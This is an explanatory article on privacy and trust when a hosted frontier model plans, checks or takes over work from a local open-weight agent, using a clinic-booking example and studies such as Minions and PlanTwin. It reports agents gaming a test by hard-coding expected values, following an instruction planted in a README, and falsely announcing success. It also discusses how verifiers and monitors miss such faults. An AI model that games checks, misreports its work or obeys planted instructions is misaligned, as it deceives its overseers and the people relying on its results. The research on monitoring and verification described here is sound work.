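# Privacy and trust when a hosted frontier model supervises a local open-weight agent

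## What does it mean for a hosted model to supervise a local one?

A hosted large language model runs on a provider's servers, and customers send it text over the network and get text back. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, which are the billions of numbers that training produced. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model and adapt it by further training, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis notes in *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. A local model is an open-weight model that runs on hardware the user controls.

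In some systems, a hosted model supervises a local model that does the work close to the user's data. The hosted model is usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Supervision can mean planning the local model's work, checking it, correcting it or taking it over. This makes privacy difficult because the hosted model can judge only what it receives, and everything it receives has left the user's machine.

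The local model in these systems usually works as an agent, meaning that software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as "open file" or "search calendar". The model writes one tool call, the software executes it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model rereads the conversation before choosing its next action. The software engineer Mane (2026) points out in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* that each step re-sends the instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation so far and the latest result. The agent's trace is the accumulated record of everything it read, reasoned, called and received.

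The local boundary is the line between the user's hardware and everything outside it. Data that crosses this boundary counts as disclosed, even if no one at the other end looks at it. The unit to watch is the payload, which is everything the device sends to the hosted model in one message. A payload often holds much more than the user typed, because the software adds context from files, earlier tasks and stored profiles.

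### A clinic with 200 letters

Suppose a clinic has 200 letters from hospital specialists about its patients. Each letter includes a name, a date of birth, a diagnosis and, somewhere in the text, a follow-up instruction such as "see again in six weeks" or "review once the scan is back". An agent has to open each letter, work out which appointment the patient needs, find a slot in the clinic's calendar and book it.

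If a hosted model does everything, the files and calendar can stay on the clinic's disk and the tools can run there, but the text of all 200 letters still goes to the provider because the model has to read each letter before choosing an action. The calendar entries it looks up are also sent, and some of them name patients who have no letter in the batch. If the developer runs the batch as one long session, with one reading step per letter and no trimming of the history, each step resends all the earlier letters, and the provider receives 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 copies of letters. The repetition mostly adds to the bill, since the first copy of each letter already discloses its contents. Using a fresh session for each letter costs less but still discloses every letter.

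If the hosted model does nothing, no letter reaches its provider. Appointment notices still go out to patients, perhaps through an outside booking portal, but that discloses information to a different recipient. The clinic, however, gets no help catching the local model's mistakes. If the local agent got 95% of the 200 letters right, ten patients would have a wrong appointment or none, and nobody would know which ten. Supervision is meant to find those ten without handing over the other 190 letters.

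### Forms of supervision

Four forms of supervision recur in the research and in working systems. They differ in when the hosted model gets involved and how much it has to read.

| Form | Who starts the exchange | What the hosted model normally receives | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The user or the local software, before work begins | The goal, the tools, a description of the data | The task and the calendar's functions |
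| Verification | The local software, once a result is ready | The result and the specification, sometimes the source material | The list of bookings, with or without the letters |
| Step correction | The local agent when it is stuck, or the software before each action | The goal, the proposed action, the recent trace | One letter and the slot the agent proposes |
| Takeover | A router at the outset, or the local agent partway through | The whole request, or the unfinished task with its trace | A letter the local agent could not resolve |

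Planning can disclose the least private information, since a plan for reading letters does not depend on what any one letter contains. In Minions, a protocol from Stanford, the hosted model splits a question about long documents into small jobs, local models run the jobs, and the hosted model combines the answers. Those answers leave the local machine, so a hosted planner that receives them gets some information about the documents even if it never reads them.

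A hosted model can also plan well in advance. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, a May 2026 retrospective by the Minions researchers Saad-Falcon and Narayan, describes a procedure in which a frontier model reads traces from the device, looks for clusters of failures and proposes changes to the local system's prompts, settings or weights. The procedure keeps only changes that make nothing worse in a test on held-out tasks. The improved system then runs entirely on the device. If the frontier model is hosted, the privacy risk comes during tuning, when whatever the traces contain leaves the device unless someone removes it first.

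For verification, Mane recommends that the reviewer read the change and the specification, "not the session that produced them," because a reviewer that must read everything the local model read moves the expense to the hosted side without reducing it. This rule also limits what is disclosed to the hosted model. It suits programming, where a code change is much shorter than the code an agent had to read to make it. He also wants the reviewer to give a verdict that software can act on: pass, fail or escalate.

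Step correction puts the hosted model inside the agent's loop. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of what such systems send out, contrasts two designs. In a cloud-centric agent, the hosted model takes part in every step and gathers context as the tool results come in. In the hybrid design, a controller on the device does the planning and routine work, and sends out a subtask only when the local model cannot do it. A supervisor that approves every action is close to the cloud-centric case, even though a local model proposes the actions, because the supervisor needs the context of each action to approve it.

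Takeover, or escalation, hands over a case entirely. The local software may send it out before the local model has tried it, which is the job of a router, or after the local answer looks doubtful, as in a cascade. Seeam and colleagues write the construction of such a message as

P = Pack(r, τ, W),

where r is the user's request, τ is the subtask to hand over, and W is the working state: the stored profile together with the history of earlier tasks. The hosted model sees P and cannot reach into the device for more. The weak point is Pack. The local software builds the payload to get the task done, so it tends to include anything that might help. In their example, a search for a dentist, the message carries an exact address, insurance identifiers, calendar details and earlier visits, although the hosted model needs only a rough location and the kind of service. The device can apply the rest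 when the list of dentists comes back.

Working systems combine these forms. In Mane's setup, a frontier model plans and reviews, and a local model on his desk carries out changes that someone has already specified.

### Why people build such systems

Confidentiality is the reason most relevant to the clinic. Saad-Falcon and Narayan observe that in almost every framework for personal agents, the local part is a thin layer of software that passes the user's emails, calendars and documents to a hosted model. Businesses also worry about the confidentiality of their customers' data. Ellis (2026), who wrote *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, founded a small software firm whose enterprise customers are very serious about controlling their data.

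Cost also favors a local agent, because agents read a lot of text and hosted providers charge by the token, a word fragment. Mane cites a study of eight frontier models in which an average agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat turn. On a machine the user already owns, an extra token costs only electricity. Ellis reports that his graphics card paid for itself within two or three months. A local agent also keeps working when the connection drops, though unsupervised until the connection returns.

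Both practitioners argue from experience for keeping a hosted model involved because it is more capable. Ellis still does most of his work with hosted models. He does not trust his local model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to work unsupervised, even though its score on a well-known programming benchmark looks close to that of Claude Opus 4.8 (77.2% against 88.6%). It falls into endless loops and invents things, especially when he compresses it to fit a consumer graphics card. Mane set a task on which the honest outcome was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all from one model family, the local agent made the test pass by writing the expected value into the code. These are small trials by individuals, but they concern the failure that matters most for supervision, a wrong result that looks finished.

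### How far local models trail hosted ones

The capability gap is the difference in task success between the hosted and the local model on the same work. Nobody has measured it on a clinic's letters, so the usual substitute is the time lag between the best hosted model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Saad-Falcon and Narayan put the lag in May 2026 at 6 to 12 months on most personal tasks. In the same month Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models of any size.

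The newest figures are similar for the very largest models. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the hosted frontier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. He used the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for tracking capability over time, on which the hosted leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, Kimi 337 and Ergo 323.

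A clinic will not run these models on a desktop computer. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The models a clinic could run have perhaps 4 to 40 billion, and Artificial Analysis scores the best of them at about 300 on the same scale. The firm re-estimates its scores from time to time, so the comparison is rough, but a good small model scores about twice as far below the leader as Kimi does. One of the top two small models is Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba released it on December 4, and its Qwen team offers it for download under a permissive licence. It runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report.

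The best estimate of how many months models of this size lag behind the frontier is older. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag might be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

Later evidence supports the warning. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) noted with astonishment that the 27-billion-parameter model's August 2026 score on this index, another Artificial Analysis measure, was one point behind those of open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60% of it uses private test questions or answers. The best hosted model then scored 58,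 and the best open-weight models available for download scored 32. According to 凤凰网, Qwen 3.8 27B now scores 20 and the new Qwen4 model 25. The revision also added harder tasks, so leaked test questions cannot explain the whole drop. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models do worse on private tests, where they are 8 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

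The lag also varies by task. Saad-Falcon and Narayan judge local models nearly as good as hosted ones at chat and simple retrieval, but clearly behind at coding and web browser tasks. The lag seems to grow with task length. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity work and found it about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on long ones. Factual knowledge is another weak spot. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters matched GPT-5 overall, and one beat it on agentic work, but both did far worse at recalling facts and avoiding made-up ones.

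This suggests that the gap between the local and hosted models would vary with the letters the clinic handles. Finding "see again in six weeks" in a letter is simple retrieval, and a current local model should manage it. If the appointment depends on a scan result that the agent must look up in another system, the task is longer and requires some medical knowledge. A supervisor would be worth using mainly for letters of that kind.

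### The usual threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who might do harm and what they can do. Seeam and colleagues spell out two assumptions that most research on these systems makes. They trust the device, including the local model, its tools and its stored data. They treat the hosted model's provider as honest but curious, meaning it answers requests faithfully but can study whatever it receives, including message metadata. They also assume a secure connection, so nobody can read the traffic in transit.

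Under these assumptions, everything in the payload counts as disclosed, so the provider's promises about deleting data do not affect the analysis. Harm can come from combining details that are harmless alone, such as an age band, a neighbourhood and an appointment type that together point to one patient. Seeam and colleagues do not count what the task itself reveals, such as an interest in dental care when someone asks for a dentist. Similarly, a provider that helps the clinic book follow-ups will learn that the clinic has patients who need them.

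The study excludes compromised devices, malicious local tools, attacks on the local model, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. It also excludes what the agent later passes to booking portals and other outside services. Finally, it assumes that the provider is honest and so never returns a plan designed to extract private data from the device, although a hosted planner sends its instructions straight to an agent that holds that data.

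Prompt injection is a practical concern for a clinic because all its letters come from outside. When Mane planted a harmless instruction in a project's README, which agents routinely read, his local agent followed it in 16 of 20 runs.

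## Can a hosted model direct the work without reading the data?

A hosted model can plan the clinic's bookings without reading any letters, but it has difficulty when a step depends on what a particular letter contains. Researchers have tried several ways around this. In the two Minions protocols, a local model reads the documents and sends extracts to the hosted model. In a design from 2026, the hosted model writes a program that runs on the device and queries a local model. In PlanTwin, the hosted model works from an abstract map of the user's files. All of these designs keep the documents on the device but still upload some information.

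### Minion and MinionS

In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) set out to cut the cost of asking a hosted model about long documents. In their simpler protocol, Minion, the hosted model chats with a small model on the user's device. The device sends the hosted model the user's question and a note that the small model can see the document. The hosted model asks for what it needs, and the small model looks in the document and replies in free text. They continue until the hosted model can answer or they reach the round limit. The device uploads the question and every reply, but never the document itself.

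The researchers tested this on questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the hosted model. GPT-4o answered 72.4% of the questions correctly when it read the full documents, and a local Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 44.4% correctly alone. Working together in Minion, the two models reached 63.0%, which is 87% of GPT-4o's score, and cost 30.4 times less than GPT-4o alone.

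The missing accuracy came from the local model's difficulty with complicated instructions and long texts. In free conversation, GPT-4o tended to give it both at once. Narayan and colleagues tested the two problems separately on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Its accuracy fell from 70% on one-part requests to 15% on four-part requests, and from 59% to 46% when they lengthened the text from one passage to 128.

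MinionS, the improved protocol, gives the local model only small, single-step jobs:

1. The device sends the question. The hosted model replies with a short Python function that cuts a document into chunks and pairs each chunk with an instruction, such as extracting the total revenue for 2015. A function of fewer than fifteen lines can produce hundreds of jobs.
2. The device runs the function on the real document, and the local model works through the jobs in parallel. For each job it either abstains or returns an extract. In the financial test, this consisted of an answer, a short explanation and a supporting quotation. The device throws away the abstentions.
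3. The device uploads the remaining results. The hosted model combines them into an answer or writes another function for a new round.

This brought accuracy up to 70.9%, or 97.9% of GPT-4o's own score, and was still 5.7 times cheaper than uploading the documents.

The medical test, LongHealth, is the closest to clinical work. It has 400 questions about fictional patients, and the researchers mixed each patient's records with those of ten others, for about 120,000 tokens per question. GPT-4o scored 74.8% when it received everything. Minion sent it about 1,900 tokens per question and scored 63.5%. MinionS, the improved protocol, scored 74.0% but sent about 19,000 tokens, ten times as many. Some of the tokens sent to GPT-4o are instructions, not patient data.

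The extracts are themselves private data. The LongHealth prompt instructs the local model to quote directly and always include the date of the visit. The example in the hosted model's prompt is a search for a named patient's tumor marker levels. An extract that combines a name, a date and a laboratory result could be the most sensitive line in the file. Minion does not limit what the local model may repeat. In *Minions*, a blog post about the same work, Eyuboglu, Biderman and Narayan write that the models themselves choose what information to share. Narayan and colleagues say they did not study privacy, though they note that privacy techniques could be added. An encrypted version of the protocol addresses only what happens to the extracts after they leave the device.

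Most of the settings that improve MinionS also increase how much it uploads to the hosted model. Going from 1 to 16 tasks per round raised accuracy by up to 14 points and doubled the tokens uploaded. Cutting documents into 5-page chunks instead of 100-page ones added 11.7 points and multiplied the tokens by 2.4. Sampling each job 32 times added 7.4 points and multiplied the tokens by five, though repeated samples of one passage presumably reveal mostly the same facts.

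A better local model writes shorter messages. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which a small model condenses a document and a larger one answers from the summary. Summaries from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were 4.6 times shorter than those from the 1.5-billion version and led to 1.6 times as many correct answers. They also carried 5.5 times as much information about the document per token, which works out to about 1.2 times as much information in total. The larger local model would save the clinic money, but its shorter messages would not necessarily reveal less.

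He et al. also sorted the errors local models made when summarizing. Of the faulty summaries, 36% gave a wrong answer, 33% gave no answer, and 30% lacked a necessary detail. A hosted model can notice a missing answer and ask again. But if the local model reports "six weeks" where the letter has "six months", the hosted model may have no information that would reveal the error.

### Programs that ask the local model questions

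MinionS uploads extracts because the hosted model has to write the final answer. At the clinic the result is a set of bookings, which the device can make itself. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, tested a design for tasks of this sort:

1. The device sends the user's request. The hosted model picks the functions that the task will need from the apps' documentation, which contains no user data.
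2. The hosted model writes a complete Python program. Wherever the program must interpret text that nobody has read yet, it calls a function that puts one question to a small local model.
3. The device runs the program. If it crashes, the device uploads the error report, and the hosted model writes a new version. After five failed attempts the task counts as failed.

In one example, the user asks the agent to repay Kristin for groceries, and the amount is somewhere in their text messages. The program has 17 steps, and all but one are ordinary code, such as looking up the contact, fetching the messages and sending the payment. The remaining step uses the local model to find how much Kristin said the user owed. A fixed search pattern could pick up another sum from the conversation. A hosted agent could find the right amount, but it would have to receive the recent messages to get that one number.

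The function lets a program use the local model's answer like any other value. The hosted model can require a number or restrict the answer to a list of choices, and it can strip out fields that are irrelevant to the question. If the text does not contain the answer, the local model must report that rather than invent one. At the clinic, the program would loop over the 200 letters, ask the local model when each patient should return, and pass the answers to the calendar.

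Radovič and colleagues assume that the request itself contains nothing private, but in their own example the full request gives the provider the friend's name, the debt, and the fact that the user's payment cards had stopped working.

#### Results on AppWorld

The test was AppWorld, a simulated world of nine everyday apps holding the data of about 100 invented people. Agents operate the apps through 457 functions, according to the *AppWorld Challenge* leaderboard. Radovič and colleagues compared their design with a program that has no local model to ask, and with an agent loop in which the hosted model reads the output of every command. These are the success rates on the 168 tasks of normal difficulty:

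| Planner | Program alone | Program with local questions | Hosted model reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 33.3% | 38.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 42.3% | 52.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 45.8% | 60.7% | 81.0% |

The local questions helped every planner, and the best one gained the most, at 14.9 points. On the 417 harder tasks, the same planner's score rose only from 36.2% to 41.5%, compared with 59.2% when it read everything. The researchers ran each configuration once, and the standard errors on the normal tasks are 3 to 4 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. A little of the improvement comes from the longer instructions describing the function, since one planner scored 1.5 points higher on tasks where it never called the local model.

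The local model can be very small. With Qwen 3.6 27B as the planner, the success rate was about the same with a 2-billion-parameter local model (61.3%) as with a 9-billion one (60.7%), and even a 0.8-billion model reached 52.4%. When models had to run the whole agent loop themselves, those under two billion parameters solved no AppWorld tasks, and none under five billion exceeded 5.9%. Answering one question about a short text is far easier for them than planning twenty steps. The local model also has less to process. When the 122-billion planner directed a 9-billion local model, the local model processed between a tenth and a hundredth of the input tokens it needed to run the loop alone, and the success rate was higher (52.4% against 45.2%).

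This case is strong for a phone but weaker for the clinic, because the best "hosted" planner in the experiment is Qwen 3.6 27B, the same open-weight model that Ellis runs on his own graphics card. An organization with a suitable machine could run the entire loop locally, and on these figures it would solve 81.0% of the tasks without uploading anything, compared with 60.7% for the split design. The researchers ran the model on a data-center card at higher precision than a consumer card usually allows, so the clinic might not match that result. But even a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose weights fit in about 6 gigabytes when compressed, reached 73% in the full loop. The split design would be worthwhile for the clinic only if a frontier planner wrote much better programs than these planners did, and nobody has published that comparison.

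#### Failure reports that explain too little

Part of the gap to the full loop comes from how the hosted model recovers from a crash. When the local model cannot find an answer in the text it received, the program stops with a "not found" error. The report labels the cause as an ambiguous question, the wrong text, insufficient text or unclassified. After such an error, the hosted model's next program failed the same way 55.6% of the time. No other type of error recurred in more than 35.6% of cases. The hosted model could not see the text, so it had little basis for changing the question. Each repeat used one of its five attempts.

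A better explanation of the failure would help, but it would have to come from the private text. If the program asks for a return date and one letter contains only "review once the scan is back", a helpful error report would quote that sentence. Radovič and colleagues propose two alternatives, neither of which they have tested. The local model could describe the failure without reproducing the data, which they call hard to do safely, or it could try to repair the program on the device and turn to the hosted model only if that fails.

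Error reports already leak a little data. Of 2,917 reports from the harder tasks, 12 (0.4%) contained messages, notes or file contents. Most of the others revealed less, such as a timestamp or that a certain file does not exist. The rate is low, but the design doesn't guarantee it, because it depends on what the software prints when it crashes.

A program that crashes halfway may also have already sent a message or made a payment, and the next version starts from that altered state. These leftover changes lowered the benchmark scores by at most 1.8 points. At a clinic, a program that crashed on letter 80 could leave 79 appointments booked, and the next version would need to avoid booking them again.

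### PlanTwin and the disclosure budget

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, let the hosted model see what the user's files are for, but not what is in them. Software on the device builds this view in four stages:

1. **Extraction.** Simple rules, with the optional help of a small local model, sort each item into a type such as code file, log, configuration or document, and tag what it can be used for.
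2. **Redaction.** Pattern matching removes names, addresses, file paths, passwords and keys.
3. **Generalization.** Coarse values replace exact ones. A file size becomes small, medium or large, and a timestamp becomes today, recent or stale.
4. **Schema projection.** The software puts what is left into a fixed form that has no field for free text.

The result is a graph of anonymous items and the relations between them, such as one item depending on another. A planning document might appear as artifact 17, described as a restricted, recent, medium-sized requirements specification that contains tables, dates and constraints and is suitable for comparison. The device uploads this graph with a list of permitted operations. The hosted model returns a plan in which each step names an operation and the items to use it on. A gatekeeper on the device checks every step against local policy and asks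 a person about risky ones. It runs the approved steps on the real data and passes the results through the last three stages before uploading them. The gatekeeper also gives some protection against harmful plans, since the hosted model can only propose steps.

#### How the budget works

An entry like artifact 17 contains no secret, but enough such details can still single out a file. PlanTwin therefore charges for each detail that it discloses about an item. The type costs 0.5 units, the item's role 2, each content tag 1, each usage tag 0.5, and each link to another item 3, because relations are very distinctive. Repeating a detail is free. The gatekeeper allows a new disclosure about item o only if

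B(o) + Δ(o) ≤ limit(o),

where B(o) is what the device has already spent on the item and Δ(o) is the cost of the new details. By these prices, the description of artifact 17 comes to 8 units before any links.

The aim is a form of anonymity. Suppose k items share the same disclosed description. Someone who has only that description can do no better than guess, and will be right 1 time in k. PlanTwin's goal allows for some outside knowledge:

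Pr(correct guess) ≤ 1/k + δ.

Here δ is the extra chance that outside knowledge provides. Yu and colleagues derive it from a number η, the most that outside knowledge can favor one candidate over another:

δ = (η − 1)(k − 1) / (k(η + k − 1)).

With 15 matching items and no outside knowledge, η is 1, δ is 0 and the chance is 6.7%. If outside knowledge can make one item five times as likely as another, the chance can rise to 26.3%. The proof assumes that matching items are equally likely beforehand and that η has an upper bound. A provider that knows which patient saw a cardiologist on Tuesday could violate the second assumption.

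The budget is meant to keep k large. Yu and colleagues prove that spending B units shrinks the group of matching items by a factor of at most e^B, provided that each detail uses at least the natural logarithm of the number of values it can take. The prototype's prices do not meet this condition. An item can have six types, so revealing its type should use up to ln 6, or about 1.8 units. At the actual price of 0.5, the condition holds only if all the files are of one type. Even with correct prices, the bound would allow 8 units to shrink the group by a factor of nearly 3,000, so the proof guarantees nothing for a clinic with 200 letters.

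Yu and colleagues' own attack shows the same weakness. They gave an attacker the description of one file and 15 candidates to match it to. Random guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the file's type raised this to 33.5%, and adding its role raised it to 78.6%, although the two details together used only 2.5 units of the budget. With all the fields, the attacker succeeded 94.1% of the time. They present this as the reason for having a budget, but they did not rerun the attack with the budget in force, so how much the budget protects against it is unknown.

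#### Results on 60 tasks

The evaluation used 60 invented tasks from ten areas, most of them in software and IT. Yu and colleagues scored each plan from 0 to 1 by comparing its approved operations with the expected ones. The score falls if the plan omits a needed operation or adds a needless one. They compared PlanTwin with uploading everything and with standard redaction, which removes recognizable personal details and sends the rest:

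| Planner | Everything uploaded | Redaction | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |

PlanTwin lost between 1% and 17% of plan quality, depending on the planner. The "less than 2.2%" in the paper's abstract refers instead to the loss from individual pipeline stages. The best local planner scored 0.567, but the largest local model tested had 9 billion parameters.

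PlanTwin uploaded none of the passwords, keys and personal details that the researchers had planted, while redaction let through 16.5% of them overall and 88% in the coding tasks. PlanTwin still uploaded none when the researchers switched off its redaction stage, because its fixed form has no field for a password. This is good evidence that raw secrets stay on the device, but it doesn't show what the descriptions reveal.

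These scores also measure plans rather than finished work. A plan can name all the right operations and still fail when the device runs them, so a PlanTwin score of 0.8 is not equivalent to an 80% success rate on AppWorld.

The budget has to be fairly generous to produce good plans. The score fell to 0.639 at half the normal limit and to 0.513 at a quarter. After 58 tasks in a row, the system had used up the budget in all ten areas and blocked eight items completely. The average score barely changed, but the score on coding tasks, which repeatedly return to the same files, dropped from 0.753 to 0.520. A clinic that ran such a system every day would eventually have to reset the budget. An honest-but-curious provider could keep everything it received before the reset, and only the new random labels that PlanTwin assigns in each session would make it harder to link those records to later ones.

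#### How fine-grained the operations should be

The list of permitted operations affects privacy as much as the graph does. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with three operations on a software project. "Process project" reveals almost nothing, but the hosted planner adds little because the local model does all the reasoning. "Read line 42 of artifact 1" gives the planner close control, but repeated requests would gradually disclose the file. They recommend an intermediate level, such as "run a security audit on artifact 1", where the hosted model sets the order of the work and the device inspects the contents.

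For the clinic, the middle level might be "extract the follow-up interval from artifact 17". All 200 letters would look nearly identical in the graph, as recent, restricted documents containing dates. This would protect anonymity very well, but the planner could not distinguish a routine letter from one that depends on a scan result. PlanTwin is better suited to a varied set of files with different roles, like a software project, than to a stack of similar ones.

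Withholding details can also prevent the hosted model from using relevant knowledge. In *PAAC* (2026), a related system by Yuan, Fang and colleagues, the hosted model plans while the device executes, and placeholders replace sensitive names. *PAAC* reports that on travel tasks without search or map tools, the hosted model could not use its own knowledge of the places involved, because the placeholders hid their names. A planner that never receives the name of a drug or a hospital department would have the same problem.

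### What each design uploads and what it loses

| Design | What the device uploads | Loss compared with a hosted model that reads everything | Planners tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minion | The question and the local model's free-text replies | 9.4 points of accuracy | GPT-4o |
| MinionS | The question and extracts, often with quotations | 1.5 points of accuracy | Mainly GPT-4o |
| Program with local questions | The request and any error reports | 5 to 21 points of task success on normal AppWorld tasks | Three open-weight Qwen models |
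| PlanTwin | An abstract graph, the permitted operations and sanitized results | 0.01 to 0.14 of plan quality | Kimi K2.5, GLM 5, MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3 Flash |

The losses come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Still, MinionS, which sends back the most content, comes closest to full performance on its own test, while the program with local questions sends back the least and falls furthest short of it. That program is also the best fit for the clinic's bookings, because the request can be general, naming no patient, and the answers go straight into the calendar. MinionS would suit a question that draws on many records, such as how a patient's kidney function has changed over ten years, if the clinic were willing to disclose the relevant values.

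The planners in these studies are all behind today's hosted models. GPT-4o dates from May 2024. In results collected by Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o passed 47% of AppWorld tasks, GPT-4.1 passed 62%, and the open-weight Qwen3-14B passed 73%, though the models ran in different agents. PlanTwin's planners were current in March 2026, but by August Ruby on Rails (2026), the web-framework project, was already testing Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM 5.3 in its own benchmark. None of the studies used a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2.

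A stronger planner would probably help, but the benefit seems to shrink beyond a certain level. With a 3-billion-parameter local model, MinionS scored 22% on LongHealth when GPT-3.5 Turbo directed it and 70% with GPT-4o. In a study by He and colleagues, replacing a 70-billion-parameter answering model with a 405-billion one improved LongHealth accuracy by only 12%, while enlarging the local model from about 1 to 7 billion improved it by 60%. *When Cloud Agents Meet Device Agents* (Rainone, Belli and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that more frontier-level computing did not consistently improve the mixed systems it tested, and that the best design depended heavily on the task. Better planning also does not supply facts that stay on the device. In the AppWorld test, the strongest planner wrote the best programs but still scored 20 points lower than when it could read the data.

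It also doesn't catch a wrong answer that causes no crash. Radovič and colleagues had a language model grade the answers of their 9-billion-parameter local model, and it graded about 95% as correct. At that rate, ten of the clinic's patients would again have a wrong appointment. Each wrong date would be in the right format, so the program would finish normally and the hosted model would receive no error report.

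## What must a supervisor see to check the local agent's work?

A supervisor can often plan from a description of the letters, but it needs evidence to check the bookings. If the local agent misreads "six months" as "six weeks", the booking looks just like many other patients' correct bookings. The supervisor needs to see the sentence in the letter to find the error.

### Four levels of access

The clinic could give the supervisor four amounts of evidence, each including the one above it:

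| What the device uploads | Errors the supervisor can newly detect | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer (the list of bookings) | Dates in the past, clashes, duplicate bookings | Misread letters, skipped letters, skipped checks |
| The answer with its reasoning | Wrong date arithmetic, conclusions that don't follow | Misreadings that the reasoning repeats, skipped letters |
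| The answer with the source passages | Misread intervals, if the right passage is attached | Passages the agent overlooked, skipped letters |
| The full trace | Letters the agent never opened, missing checks, failed calendar calls | Letters that never reached the folder |

If the agent skips a letter, it makes no booking, so the list has no entry for the supervisor to inspect. A supervisor that knows there were 200 letters might notice that there are only 199 bookings, but it could not tell which patient was missing. If the agent had also booked another patient twice, the totals would match.

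*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether a verifier, a model that judges whether another model's work is correct, can detect an agent's faults from its final reply. The agent worked at a simulated customer-support desk, where it had to check that a customer was eligible before issuing a refund. Mohammadi planted one fault in each copy of a correct run and gave the verifier, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Four of the six types of fault, such as skipping the eligibility check, left the reply unchanged. The verifier flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because it had received the same text.

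Mohammadi therefore recommends measuring a verifier by its paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged.

If a fault doesn't change what the verifier receives, the expected Δ is zero for any verifier that relies on that input alone, however capable the verifier is. At the clinic, this would apply to an agent that books the right slot without first checking whether the patient already has an appointment.

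A supervisor cannot safely rely on the agent's own report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks by agents from eight model families. In 45% to 48% of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent ended by announcing a success that the database contradicted, such as a refund that did not exist. The clinic's agent could likewise falsely report 200 completed bookings.

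If the supervisor also sees the agent's reasoning, it can catch mistakes the agent made between reading the letter and making the booking. If the agent wrote that six weeks from January 5 is February 26, the supervisor can see that the date should be February 16. It still can't tell whether the letter gives six weeks. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on small models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, monitors limited to a model's actions did much worse than monitors that read its reasoning. But reasoning can make an error more convincing. In Advani's customer-service data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of failures. It tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

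If the source passage is attached, the supervisor can compare "six months" with the booking and find the misreading. But the local agent chooses which passage to attach. A letter might give "six weeks" in its summary and "six months if the scan is clear" on the second page. An agent that missed the second page would attach only the summary, and the booking would look correct. Sending the whole letter solves this but discloses everything else in it, including the diagnosis.

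A full trace records which files the agent opened, which checks it ran and whether the calendar accepted each booking. It would reveal a skipped letter, but it would also disclose everything the agent read. When Mohammadi gave the same Qwen model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. The instruction also mattered. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it caught just 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had called the wrong tool. The step-by-step check rarely compared the reply with the record, so it could miss promises the agent had invented. It caught one such promise all 8 times it appeared, but three others only once in 42 cases.

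Those faults were planted, and they broke a written procedure that the verifier had been given. Ordinary failures seem harder to spot. When Mohammadi let an agent work freely, the step-by-step check flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that a rule checker had marked as faulty. Advani tested five verifiers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a verifier rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). None scored above 0.65, even with the full conversation and the task's exact requirements. They tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success. These verifiers are older than today's hosted models, but the result suggests that a supervisor with a full trace can still miss errors that the trace makes detectable.

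### Verdicts on a partial trace

A supervisor's view can range from a single passage to the whole trace. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took 2,203 recorded cases from four agent benchmarks and hid parts of each record from seven verifier models. The work stayed the same, so any change in the verdict came from the change in view or from chance.

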